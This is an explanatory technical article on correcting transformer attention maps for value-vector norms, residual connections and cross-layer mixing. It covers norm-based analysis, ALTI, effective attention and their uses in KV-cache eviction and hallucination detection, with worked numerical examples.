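# Correcting attention maps for vector norms, residual connections and mixing across layers

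## How attention maps are read and what they leave out

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and today's large language models descend from it. In each of a transformer's successive layers, a step called attention updates every token's vector with information from across the sequence, giving each contributing token a weight between 0 and 1. An attention map is a table of these weights, with one row per updated token.

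The table is easy to compute and draw, but it leaves out several things the network does with the weights. People often overlook this and take a large weight to mean that one token mattered a lot to another. Researchers have worked out corrections for these omissions, mostly between 2019 and 2023 on BERT, a Google language model, so most of the evidence comes from a model that is small and old by 2026 standards.

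### Inside one transformer layer

A layer receives one vector per token, called a hidden vector, and returns a new one for each. It applies attention and then a small feed-forward network, and only attention moves information between positions.

Attention runs in several parallel units called heads. Each head multiplies every incoming vector by three learned matrices, which gives each token a query, a key and a value. To decide how much weight token i gives to token j, the head takes the dot product of i's query and j's key (it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results) and divides by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key. A function called softmax then turns a row of these scores into positive numbers that sum to 1:

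αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ / √d)

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight. Dividing by √d keeps the scores moderate. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without it, the dot products of high-dimensional vectors would grow so large that almost no gradient would pass through the softmax during training.

The head computes the weights without using the values, then multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results. Another matrix, the output projection, maps that sum back to the full width of the model. In the original transformer, each token's vector has 512 entries, and each of the 8 heads uses queries, keys and values with 64 entries.

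Because all of this is matrix multiplication, the order can change: project each value first, weight it afterwards. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, used this to write a head's output for token i as

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where f(x), the transformed vector, is the token's value after the head's output projection. It is what the head would add for that token at full weight. So a head's output has two ingredients, α and f(x), and an attention map shows only α.

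The layer adds the output of all the heads to the incoming vector through a path called the residual connection. Layer normalisation then shifts and rescales the entries of the sum to a standard average and spread, and applies a learned scale and offset. Next, the feed-forward network processes each position separately. In the original design, it widens the vector from 512 entries to 2,048, sets the negative entries to zero and narrows the result back to 512. This step has its own residual connection and normalisation. The next layer computes its queries, keys and values from the resulting vectors, which already mix several tokens.

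### BERT and its special tokens

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a model built as a stack of such layers. The base version has 12 layers of 12 heads, vectors of 768 entries and 110 million parameters, so it produces 144 attention maps for every input. The large version has 24 layers of 16 heads. Any token in BERT can attend to tokens on both sides of it, so its maps fill the whole square. In GPT models, tokens attend only to the left, so half the square stays empty.

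BERT was trained on two tasks, both using text from books and English Wikipedia. In the main task, it had to predict a random 15% of the tokens from context. A placeholder hid most of these tokens, but it never appears when the model is later used, so only 80% were replaced with it, while 10% were swapped for a random token and 10% were left unchanged. In the other task, BERT had to predict whether the second of two stretches of text followed the first in the source, as it did in half of the examples.

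The second task is the reason for the delimiter tokens, which mark the structure of the input and don't represent words. Every input starts with [CLS], whose final vector is used as a summary for classification, and [SEP] marks the end of each stretch of text. Both have rows and columns in the attention map, as words do, and [SEP] receives a lot of weight in many heads.

### The usual reading

*Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) describes an attention map as an L × L array of weights that each head produces for an input of L tokens, from which an analyst can see which tokens the head attends to most. Analysts usually look along a row for the largest weight and assume that the corresponding token matters most for the token being updated.

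When Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, they mentioned as a "side benefit" that self-attention could make models more interpretable, and they pointed to heads whose behaviour seemed to follow sentence structure. In *Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation Learns Anaphora Resolution*, Voita, Serdyukov and colleagues (2018) gave an English–Russian translation model access to the previous sentence through a single attention layer. They averaged the weights over heads and ranked English words by how much weight they gave to that context. "It" ranked highest, at 0.376, which makes sense because Russian needs the gender of whatever "it" refers to. But most of the weight went to the markers for the beginning and end of the context sentence. The researchers guessed that the model attended to these markers when it was using nothing from the context, so they left the markers and punctuation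 out of their count. This is an early case of analysts noticing that a token's attention weight can differ from its contribution, and correcting for the difference by hand.

Also in 2018, Raganato and Tiedemann, in *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, reported heads in translation models that mark grammatical relations. Many similar studies followed the release of BERT. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, defended the method on the grounds that "an attention weight has a clear meaning", which is how much one word counts when the model computes the next representation of another. They treated each head as a classifier that predicts, for each word, the other word it attends to most, and checked these predictions against annotated grammar. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic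 Dependencies?*, applied much the same rule to BERT-large and to RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT. Vig (2019), in *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models*, released a tool for drawing the maps and presented attention as helpful for interpreting a model's decisions. Kobayashi and colleagues list eight studies from 2018 and 2019 that analysed attention through its weights.

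Even this simple reading involves choices. BERT splits some words into pieces, about 8% of words in the data that Clark and colleagues used. They added up the weights going to a word's pieces and averaged the weights coming from them. Like Htut and colleagues, they also ignored [CLS] and [SEP] when looking for the largest weight. Clark and colleagues found that this made little difference to most heads' accuracy. Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) questioned the practice in *A Primer in BERTology*, a survey of more than 150 studies. They argued that if attention to special tokens matters when the model runs, conclusions drawn from word-to-word weights alone do not seem warranted. They also warned that published pictures of attention are often hand-picked examples.

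In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed attention heads from a translation model. They could remove 38 of the 48 heads in the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, and lose only 0.15 BLEU, a very small drop in the standard translation score. The heads with specialised, often linguistically recognisable roles were the last to be removed. This supports the view that such roles are real, using a measured effect of removing heads that attention maps don't show.

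### Three questions behind one map

Part of the trouble is that analysts bring different questions to the same table.

An attention map shows completely what a head attends to, because attending to a token means giving it weight. Kovaleva and colleagues sort maps by shape into vertical stripes, diagonals, a mixture of the two, blocks, and everything else. These categories describe where heads put their weight, so nothing in the rest of the layer could prove the description wrong.

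How much of a layer's output vector for "bark" came from "dogs" depends only partly on the attention weight. It also depends on the values, the output projection, the old vector for "bark", and how normalisation and the feed-forward network change the sum.

Most people outside the field want to know which input words determine the prediction. That depends on every layer, plus the final step that turns vectors into a prediction. A token can supply much of one layer's output and still make no difference to the prediction, because later layers may not use what it supplied.

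A raw attention map leaves out three things that affect how much each token contributes to the output. It omits the size of the transformed vectors, so a large weight on a vector with almost no length looks like a large contribution. It also omits the residual connection, which carries a token's own earlier vector past the heads regardless of their weights. Above the first layer, it omits the mixing that has already happened, so a column labelled "dogs" stands for a vector that already contains parts of other tokens.

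### The dispute over explanation

In 2019, researchers disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions, mostly in an older kind of network. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied BiLSTMs, which read a text word by word in both directions, with one attention layer on top. Attention weights ranked words quite differently from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in a word. On film reviews the rank correlation averaged 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. Jain and Wallace could also change the weights drastically without changing the output. In one negative review, the network gave the most attention to "waste", but weights that favored "was" produced the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but not the second test, because it set the weights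 directly for each review, whereas a real network computes them with parameters trained together with the rest of the model. They instead trained whole models to match the original's predictions with different weights. This worked, but the weights differed less from the originals than in the earlier test, and a simpler network given these weights mostly did worse. On film reviews its F1 score (a measure of accuracy) was 0.700, against 0.905 with the original weights. They concluded that attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation", and that whether this is enough depends on whether one wants a plausible account of a prediction or a faithful one.

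Researchers still disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's output. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the weights in trained text classifiers and found that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe guide to it. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) concluded that the answer depends on the task. When a model classifies a single text, the weights work more like a gate on the signal, and shuffling them has little effect. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, argued that the formal case against attention as an explanation contains errors and that the effective part of attention does help determine a model's output.

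When Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on the same film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. They suspected that the correlation was lower with the BiLSTM because each of its vectors can be influenced by every word in the text, whereas a heatmap presents weights on those vectors as weights on individual words. The two encoders may differ in other ways, so the result is only suggestive. A transformer has the same earlier-mixing problem, since it mixes its tokens again in every layer.

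### A three-token example

This invented example illustrates what attention maps leave out. It uses a transformer with two layers, one head in each, and the three tokens "dogs", "bark" and [SEP]. Each row below shows how the token on the left spreads its attention.

| Layer | Updated token | Weight on "dogs" | Weight on "bark" | Weight on [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "dogs" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
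| 1 | "bark" | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | [SEP] | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | "dogs" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | "bark" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | [SEP] | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The raw attention maps suggest that "bark" depends mainly on [SEP]. The weight from "bark" to [SEP] is 0.6 in both layers, and averaging the two maps gives 0.6 for [SEP], 0.25 for "dogs" and 0.15 for "bark" itself. An analyst who sets delimiter tokens aside and looks for the other word with the most attention, as Clark and colleagues did, would instead name "dogs", the subject of the verb. Both readings use the same weights, which give no reason to prefer either.

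The transformed vectors contain the missing information. Suppose their norms (Euclidean lengths) are 2.0 for "dogs", 1.5 for "bark" and 0.2 for [SEP] in both layers, although in a real model they would differ across layers and heads. [SEP], which has the largest weight, then has a vector one tenth as long as that of "dogs".

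## Weighting attention by the length of the vectors it carries

The most direct correction multiplies each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed this in 2020 and called it norm-based analysis. It uses only the head's matrices and the vectors that enter the layer, and it requires no retraining.

### From weights to contributions

With the output projection moved inside the sum, a head's output for token i is Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ). Written out, the transformed vector is

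f(x) = (xW_V + b_V) W_O

where W_V and b_V are the matrix and the constant vector (the bias) that turn a hidden vector x into a value, and W_O is the output projection. Every token has a term of its own in the sum, and the norm of that term, ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, is the token's contribution. Because a weight is never negative, this equals the weight times ‖f(xⱼ)‖. Nothing in the algebra is approximate. The terms add up exactly to the head's output, and the only debatable step is the decision to compare them by length.

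Using the norm of the value without applying W_O takes less computation but can rank tokens wrongly, because W_O stretches some directions and shrinks others as it maps a BERT-base value from 64 entries to 768. Suppose two tokens have the values (2, 0) and (0, 2), and W_O triples the first entry and cuts the second to a tenth. Both values have norm 2, but with an attention weight of 1, the head would add a vector of length 6 for the first token and 0.2 for the second.

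In the invented example, the "bark" row of layer 1 changes as follows.

| Token | Attention weight | Norm of f(x) | Weight × norm | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dogs" | 0.30 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| "bark" | 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| [SEP] | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

[SEP] drops from first place to last, and "dogs" now accounts for more than two thirds of the total. The last column shows each product divided by that total, 0.87, only to allow comparison with the raw weights. The undivided products are worth keeping too, because a head that adds almost nothing can have the same shares as one that adds a great deal. The total would equal the length of the head's output only if all three vectors pointed the same way. If "dogs" pointed in exactly the opposite direction to the other two, the output would have a length of only 0.33.

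For the same reason, the analyst has to add up the vectors from a layer's heads before taking the norm, ‖Σₕ αʰᵢⱼ fʰ(xⱼ)‖, where h runs over the heads. If one head adds (1, 0) for "dogs" and another adds (−1, 0), the two norms sum to 2, but the layer as a whole receives nothing from "dogs". Values from different heads lie in separate spaces and can be added only after projection, which is another reason to include W_O. The layer also adds a constant vector after the projection, which Kobayashi and colleagues leave out because it doesn't depend on the tokens.

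### How much norms vary in BERT

If every transformed vector in a head had the same length, or norm, multiplying the attention weights by it would not change their relative sizes. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore measured how much the norms vary in BERT-base, using 992 sequences from Wikipedia. Each sequence was two consecutive paragraphs, cut to at most 128 tokens in total. For each head, they calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the norms divided by their mean. It averaged 0.22 across heads, so a norm typically lies between 0.78 and 1.22 times its head's mean. In the most variable head, the fourth in layer 2, the norms ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

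For two ordinary words, the correction is usually modest. A token with weight 0.3 and a norm at the low end of the typical range still contributes more than a token with weight 0.1 and a norm at the high end (0.23 versus 0.12, in units of the mean norm). The order changes when the weights are close or when one of the norms is far from typical, as with [SEP], full stops and commas, whose transformed vectors tend to be short where their weights are large.

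Most of this variation seems to come from the learned matrices. The hidden vectors that enter a layer vary less in length, with an average coefficient of variation of 0.12, probably because layer normalisation has just evened them out. In the heads that Kobayashi and colleagues sampled, the transformation f stretches some directions at least 1.8 times as much as others, so two hidden vectors of equal length can have quite different lengths after it.

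They suspected that BERT uses this to reduce the influence of common words, which give little information about what a hidden word might be. To check, they averaged each token's norm and weight over all 144 heads and compared both averages with the word's frequency rank (1 is the most common) in a reconstruction of BERT's training text. The rank correlation with the norm was 0.75, so rarer words tend to have longer transformed vectors. The correlation with the weight was only 0.06.

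They concluded that BERT discounts common words through the norm and not through the weight, which slightly understates the weight's role. When they left out the delimiter tokens, full stops and commas, the correlation with the norm was still 0.69, but the correlation with the weight rose to 0.28. Among ordinary words, the weights also tend to be higher for rarer ones, but this tendency is much weaker than it is for the norms, so a raw attention map will still tend to overrate words like "the".

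### The word alignment test

None of this proves that norms measure contribution better than weights do. For evidence from outside the network, Kobayashi and colleagues turned to German-to-English translation. In a translation model, the decoder writes the English sentence and attends to the German words as it does so. An analyst can guess which German word an English word translates by picking the one with the largest weight, but earlier studies had found such guesses poor. Kobayashi and colleagues asked whether picking the word with the largest norm would give better guesses.

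They trained a German–English transformer with six layers and four heads per layer on proceedings of the European Parliament, five times from different random seeds. They tested it on 508 sentence pairs in which people had marked the matching words. The model was given the human translations word by word instead of writing its own. Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019) had used this procedure in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* because marking up each model's own output by hand would cost too much.

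The score is the alignment error rate. If A is the set of word pairs the method proposes, S the pairs the annotators were sure of, and P the pairs they considered at least possible, it is

1 − (|A∩S| + |A∩P|) / (|A| + |S|)

in per cent, with 0 for perfect agreement. To score a whole layer, the researchers summed the weights over its heads, or summed the vectors and then took the norm. If the top choice was the marker at the end of the German sentence, they counted the English word as having no match.

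At every step, the decoder takes in the previous English word and has to produce the next one. When it takes in "a" and should produce "student", heads in the early layers attend to "ein", and heads in the later layers attend to "Schüler". An analyst can therefore look for the match for "student" either at the step where the model produces it (the output setting) or one step later, when the model takes it in (the input setting). The input setting is easier because the model always has the right previous word but may fail to predict the right next one.

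| What is ranked | Output setting | Input setting |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, average of all layers | 68.4 | 68.5 |
| Norms, average of all layers | 62.9 | 60.4 |
| Weights, best layer | 47.7 ± 1.7 | 29.8 ± 3.7 |
| Norms, best layer | 41.4 ± 1.4 | 25.0 ± 1.5 |
| Norms, layer with the largest average norm | 83.0 | 25.0 |
| Norms, head with the largest average norm | 87.1 | 35.5 |

Norms gave lower error than weights in both settings. On the same test, fast_align and GIZA++, two programs built for this task, have error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. The best layer's norms have an error rate between those two in the input setting and far above both in the output setting. The improvement of 4.8 points in the input setting is not much larger than the spread between seeds for raw weights. But norms also did better when the researchers repeated the experiment with eight heads per layer, lowering the best-layer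 error from 49.3% to 43.4% in one setting and from 38.7% to 26.3% in the other.

The "best" layer is the one that agrees most with the human answers, so an analyst without those answers wouldn't know which to pick. Choosing the layer with the largest norms doesn't require human answers, and in the input setting it finds the best layer. The single head with the largest norms also does well in that setting in four of the five seeds, with errors between 23.6% and 25.7%, but its 77.5% error in the fifth raises the average to 35.5%. Choosing by norm does very badly in the output setting, where the head with the largest norms gets 87.1% wrong, more than twice the error of the best layer.

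Kobayashi and colleagues did not explain this, but a possible reason can be inferred from the figures. A layer's average norm doesn't depend on how the analyst reads off the matches, so the rule picks the same layer in both settings. In the input setting, that appears to be layer 2, which tracks the input word, so its matches are off by one when scored against the output word. If so, large norms identify a layer that matters, but not which word it is processing.

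A more serious doubt is that most of the gain in this test may come from discounting one or two tokens, and little from differences among ordinary words. Raw weights go wrong largely because they concentrate on the end-of-sentence marker, whose transformed vector is very short. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, tried the crude alternative of setting the weights on that marker and on the final punctuation mark to zero, then ranking the remaining weights as before. The errors were 39.3 in the output setting and 23.5 in the input setting, both slightly better than with norms. With norms, though, nobody has to name those tokens in advance, and they can differ between models. In one of the five models that Ferrando and Costa-jussà trained, the token with the near-zero values was the final full stop instead of the end-of-sentence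 marker.

Human annotators' word alignments also don't always match what contributed to the model's output. When the model in the paper's example produced "gentlemen", it relied heavily on the English words "ladies and" that came before it. An annotator would still match "gentlemen" to a German word. A faithful account of this step would give the German sentence little credit, and the alignment test would count that as a mistake.

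### Why plain gradients have the same problem

Ding and colleagues had used gradients for alignment, averaging them over many noisy copies of the input. Kobayashi and colleagues report that norms from the layer with the largest average norm did better in the input setting. They also argue that plain gradients have the same fault as raw attention weights. In a simple sum, b = Σ ka, the gradient of b with respect to one of the inputs a is its coefficient k, however large or small that input is. An attention weight is also a coefficient, and it does not reflect the length of the vector it multiplies.

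For a single head with fixed attention weights, the derivative of the head's output with respect to xⱼ is αᵢⱼ times the matrix W_V W_O. That matrix is the same for every token, so the size of the derivative ranks tokens exactly as the raw weights do, and [SEP] would again come first in the "bark" row. In a real network, the weights also change when xⱼ changes, which Kobayashi and colleagues acknowledge their linear example leaves out. The argument also applies only to plain gradients. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the input, which restores the missing size in the linear case and gives ka.

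### Vectors that cancel each other

The main objection to norms is that they ignore direction. Suppose a head's three weighted vectors are (3, 0), (−3, 0.5) and (0, 1), which add up to (0, 1.5). The two long vectors almost cancel, so the shortest one contributes 1.0 of the sum's 1.5 units, but norm-based analysis ranks it last.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, gave two reasons to expect this problem in real models. First, hidden vectors in a transformer tend to point in much the same direction, but the transformed vectors are more spread out, and in the first layers they point in almost any direction. Second, a few entries in these vectors have extremely large values, which can dominate the Euclidean norm because it squares every entry.

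Their method, ALTI, asks how close each token's vector comes to the sum. It measures closeness with the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between entries without squaring them. With yᵢ for the output, tⱼ for token j's term in the sum, and ‖·‖₁ for the Manhattan length, the distance and the contribution are

dᵢⱼ = ‖yᵢ − tⱼ‖₁

cᵢⱼ = max(0, ‖yᵢ‖₁ − dᵢⱼ) / Σₖ max(0, ‖yᵢ‖₁ − dᵢₖ)

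ALTI assigns zero contribution to any vector whose distance from the output is greater than the output's length. It also includes the residual connection and layer normalisation in the sum, unlike norm-based analysis of a single head.

| Vector | Norm | Share by norm | Share along the output | Distance to the output | ALTI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3.00 | 0.43 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| (−3, 0.5) | 3.04 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 4.0 | 0 |
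| (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1 |

ALTI puts the short vector first, as it should. It also overshoots, since (−3, 0.5) supplied a third of the output and gets nothing.

Even in this example, the norm of a term is exactly the distance the output moves when that term is removed and the others stay fixed. Removing (3, 0) moves the output 3 units, to (−3, 1.5), while removing (0, 1) moves it only 1 unit. The norms therefore correctly measure how much the output would change without each term, although they are misleading here about what the output consists of.

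How well norms measure each vector's share of the output depends on the vectors' directions. When they all point the same way, shares by norm are exact. When they are perpendicular, each vector's share grows with the square of its length, so norms rank the vectors correctly but understate the differences between their shares. The ranking can be wrong when some vectors point against others. Ferrando and colleagues found near-random directions in the early layers, which suggests that most pairs are closer to perpendicular than opposed, though an average can hide cases of cancellation.

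Their experiments favour distance fairly clearly. They ranked input words by each measure, combining the layers in the same way, then removed the top-ranked words and recorded how far the probability of the model's answer fell. For BERT on short film reviews, the average drop was 0.300 with distances and 0.134 with norms. Distances gave the larger drop in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. Both measures were Euclidean here, so the handling of outlier entries can't explain the difference. Switching to Manhattan distance increased the 0.300 drop slightly, to 0.317. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of direction, because only the distance measure cuts weak contributions to zero.

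The advantage is smaller on word alignment. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the German–English test on the fifth layer in the output setting. Distances gave an error of 38.8, compared with 41.4 for norms and 42.5 for norms that include the residual connection and normalisation. But masking the end-of-sentence marker and the final punctuation in the raw weights gave 39.3, and the half-point difference between that and distances is well within the spread between seeds.

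### Choosing which cached tokens to keep

Norm-based analysis has since found a practical use in large language models. When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with every token and can take up more memory than the model itself. One remedy is to discard the entries for the tokens that matter least, and early methods used only attention weights to identify them.

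Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator*, multiplied each token's accumulated attention by the Manhattan norm of its value vector. They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna with half the cache removed. This weighting beat each of two methods based on attention alone in 12 to 14 of 16 long-text tasks, depending on the model and the method, mostly by small margins.

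Guo and colleagues had to make an exception by hand and always keep the first few tokens. In most heads, the first token and one other early token, often a full stop or a line break, receive very large attention weights while their values have norms close to zero. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. The method would discard them because the product of their weight and norm is so small, but models perform much worse without them.

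This happens because the softmax makes the weights in a row sum to 1, so removing a token shifts its weight to the others. Removing [SEP] from the "bark" row raises the weight on "dogs" from 0.30 to 0.75 and the weight on "bark" from 0.10 to 0.25. The contribution of "dogs" grows from 0.60 to 1.50. [SEP] added almost nothing itself, but its weight reduced the contributions of the other two tokens to 40% of what they would have been without it.

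Zhang, Gurses and colleagues (2026), in *DropKV*, rank tokens by a formula that includes this effect. If a token has weight p and value v, and the head's output before projection is a, removing the token shifts that output by exactly

p / (1 − p) × (a − v)

For a token with weight 0.6 and a value vector near zero, the shift is about 1.5 times the size of the output, so this ranking keeps attention sinks that a plain product of weight and norm would discard. When tests kept only 5% or 10% of the cache, this ranking was more accurate than the other methods compared, including some that already took values into account.

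Like ALTI, the formula in *DropKV* compares vectors with the output, but closeness has the opposite meaning. In ALTI, a token contributes more when its weighted vector is closer to the output. *DropKV* uses the unweighted value, and a token whose value equals the output can be removed without any effect, because the remaining tokens already average to that output. The same token may still account for a good part of the output when measured by norms or ALTI. An analyst therefore has to decide whether to measure what a token adds to the output or how much the output would change without it.

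Other cache methods differ mainly in how much of the full calculation they keep:

- *PagedEviction* (2025) is the closest to ranking by value norm alone. It divides the norm of the value by the norm of the key and computes no attention scores, on the grounds that tokens with short keys tend to attract more attention.
- *AhaKV* (2025) multiplies accumulated attention by the squared value norm, smoothed over neighbouring tokens, and *DistillCache* (2026) uses the value norm as one of five features of a token.
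- *CriticalKV* (2025) includes the output projection. Its bound on the change in a head's output uses the attention weights and the Manhattan norms of the projected values, which makes it nearly the same quantity as in norm-based analysis.
- *CAOTE* (2025) scores each token by the change in attention output that its removal causes, as *DropKV* does.
- *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression* (2026) also works with projected values, and sums the changes over all heads to get the effect on the layer.

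### Detecting hallucinations

Attention maps are also used to detect hallucinations, meaning statements that a model made up, but the case for norms is weaker here. Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, trained a classifier to find made-up passages from three statistics of the attention map: how much attention each token receives, how evenly that attention is spread across the tokens it comes from, and how evenly the token spreads its own. They ran it with raw weights and with weights multiplied by ‖f(x)‖. With attention maps from Llama 3 8B, the norms raised the F1 score on summaries from 42.7 to 44.5, lowered it on question answering from 56.3 to 55.6, and left it almost unchanged on texts generated from data tables (55.3 to 55.2). A classifier that receives each head's statistics separately may be able to learn which weights to discount,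 which would leave the norms little to add.

Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, used norms only to understand a detector that already worked without them. The detector uses only the amount of attention that the strongest sinks receive in each head. The layers it relied on most tended to be middle layers in which the norms of the attention output differed most between hallucinated and correct answers. They infer that the useful sinks are the ones with long value vectors, which affect the output, unlike the first token, whose value vector is close to zero. The pattern doesn't hold in some layers, and they caution that it doesn't establish a cause.

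## Removing the part of attention that cannot affect the output

Norm-based analysis measures each token's vector separately, but a head passes on only the sum of those vectors, and different attention weights can produce the same sum. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proved that this happens once an input is long enough compared with the head's dimension, the number of entries in its value vectors. The paper calls attention weights identifiable if the head's output for a given input fixes them uniquely. In BERT-base, where the dimension is 64, the weights stop being identifiable at 66 tokens. The paper proposed effective attention, which removes the part of the weights whose contributions to the sum cancel out.

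### More weights than equations

Take one row of an attention map, a = (α₁, …, αₙ), for an input of n tokens, and stack the transformed vectors f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) as the rows of a matrix T. The head's output for the token in question is

y = aT

Suppose an analyst knows y and T and wants to solve for a. There are n unknown weights. The output has 768 entries in BERT-base, which looks like plenty of equations, but most of them are redundant. Each transformed vector comes from a value with only d = 64 entries, and the output projection can't add independent directions. The rank of T, which is the number of rows that are not combinations of the others, therefore has an upper bound:

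rank(T) ≤ min(n, d)

If n is greater than d, T has a left null space of at least n − d dimensions, made up of the row vectors ã for which ãT = 0. Adding any of these vectors to the attention weights a does not change the head's output, because (a + ã)T = aT. The rest of the network receives only this output from the head, so its prediction does not change either.

The new weights must also be a possible softmax output, so they must be positive and sum to 1. For the sum to stay at 1, the entries of ã must add up to zero. This extra equation leaves at least n − d − 1 dimensions, so the proof needs an input of more than d + 1 tokens. Keeping the weights positive removes no further dimensions, because softmax weights are always above zero and a small enough step in any remaining direction keeps them there.

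The smallest example has three tokens with the one-dimensional values 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) give an output of 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2, and the weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) also give 2. In fact every row of the form

(0.2 + t, 0.6 − 2t, 0.2 + t)

gives 2, from (0, 1, 0) at one end to (0.5, 0, 0.5) at the other. A head that attends almost entirely to the middle token and a head that almost ignores it can have the same output. With only the first two tokens this could not happen, because weights of w and 1 − w give 2 − w, which determines w.

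### Computing effective attention

Any row of weights splits into a part inside the null space and a part perpendicular to it. Effective attention is the perpendicular part:

a⊥ = a − (projection of a onto the null space of T)

The effective attention gives the same output as a, and it is the shortest row of numbers that does. In the example, the perpendicular part has to be a multiple of (1, 2, 3). Since 1² + 2² + 3² = 14, multiplying (1, 2, 3) by 2/14 gives the required output of 2. The effective attention is therefore (0.14, 0.29, 0.43) for both sets of weights, and for every other row on the line.

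Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, spelled out how to compute this with a singular value decomposition, which factors a matrix into perpendicular directions and the strength of each (its singular value). For each head and input:

1. Save the attention map A and the matrix V of value vectors, one row per token. V has the same null space as T as long as the output projection loses no dimensions.
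2. Factor V into UΣWᵀ.
3. Take the columns of U that have a singular value of zero, including the extra columns that have no singular value because V has more rows than columns. They span the null space. (Sun and Marasović write "rows" here, but with this factorisation the vectors are columns.)
4. From each row a of A, subtract (a·u)u for every such column u.

A computer rarely returns an exact zero in step 3, so the analyst needs a threshold below which values count as zero. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, set it to the largest singular value times the matrix's larger dimension times the machine's rounding error, about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Keeping the other columns, Uᵣ, and computing A⊥ = AUᵣUᵣᵀ is also quicker, because Uᵣ has at most d columns.

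BERT-base needs 144 decompositions per input. In Sun and Marasović's tests, computing them roughly doubled the model's evaluation time, from 29 to 58 seconds on their quickest dataset and from 11 to 21 minutes on their slowest. They suggest using only part of the data when speed matters.

### Short and long inputs

Brunner and colleagues compared raw and effective attention in BERT on the Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues had used, which have at most 128 tokens. Below 64 tokens the two were identical, with a correlation of 1, but beyond that the correlation fell as the inputs grew. Kobayashi and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the comparison.

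The bound gives the minimum number of independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output.

| Tokens | Head dimension | Output unchanged | Output and row sum unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| 128 | 64 | 64 | 63 |
| 512 | 64 | 448 | 447 |
| 8,000 | 128 | 7,872 | 7,871 |

The last line represents a current language model with 128-dimensional heads and a moderately long prompt. At the final token, more than 98% of the directions in which the attention weights could change have no effect on the head's output. Effective attention takes more computation in a model that attends only to the left, because each row needs its own projection. Token 500 can draw on only the first 500 values, so its row has a different null space from the row of token 501. A single projection for the whole map could assign effective weight to tokens that the head cannot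 attend to.

These counts overstate the practical ambiguity because they don't show how far the weights can move in each direction. Brunner and colleagues note that a weight close to zero can barely decrease. If the three-token head has weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), its output is 1.03, and the only valid rows with that output lie between (0.97, 0.03, 0) and (0.985, 0, 0.015). The weights are still not unique, but every alternative gives at least 97% to the first token. The weights of a head that concentrates on a few tokens in a long prompt may be similarly constrained, whatever the dimension of its null space.

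### What effective attention can get wrong

Effective weights are harder to interpret than raw ones because they can be negative and need not sum to 1 (in the first example they sum to 0.86). Brunner and colleagues accept this and suggest that the signs may carry useful information.

Naim and Asher see it as a defect and propose "efficient attention", which adds a column of ones to T before the projection. This keeps the sum of the weights at 1, and both sets of weights in the first example become (0.33, 0.33, 0.33). The weights can still be negative, although Naim and Asher claim to prove that they can't. For (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), their method gives about (0.82, 0.33, −0.15). The method also restores some of what effective attention removes, since the difference between (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) and (0.14, 0.29, 0.43) contributes nothing to the output.

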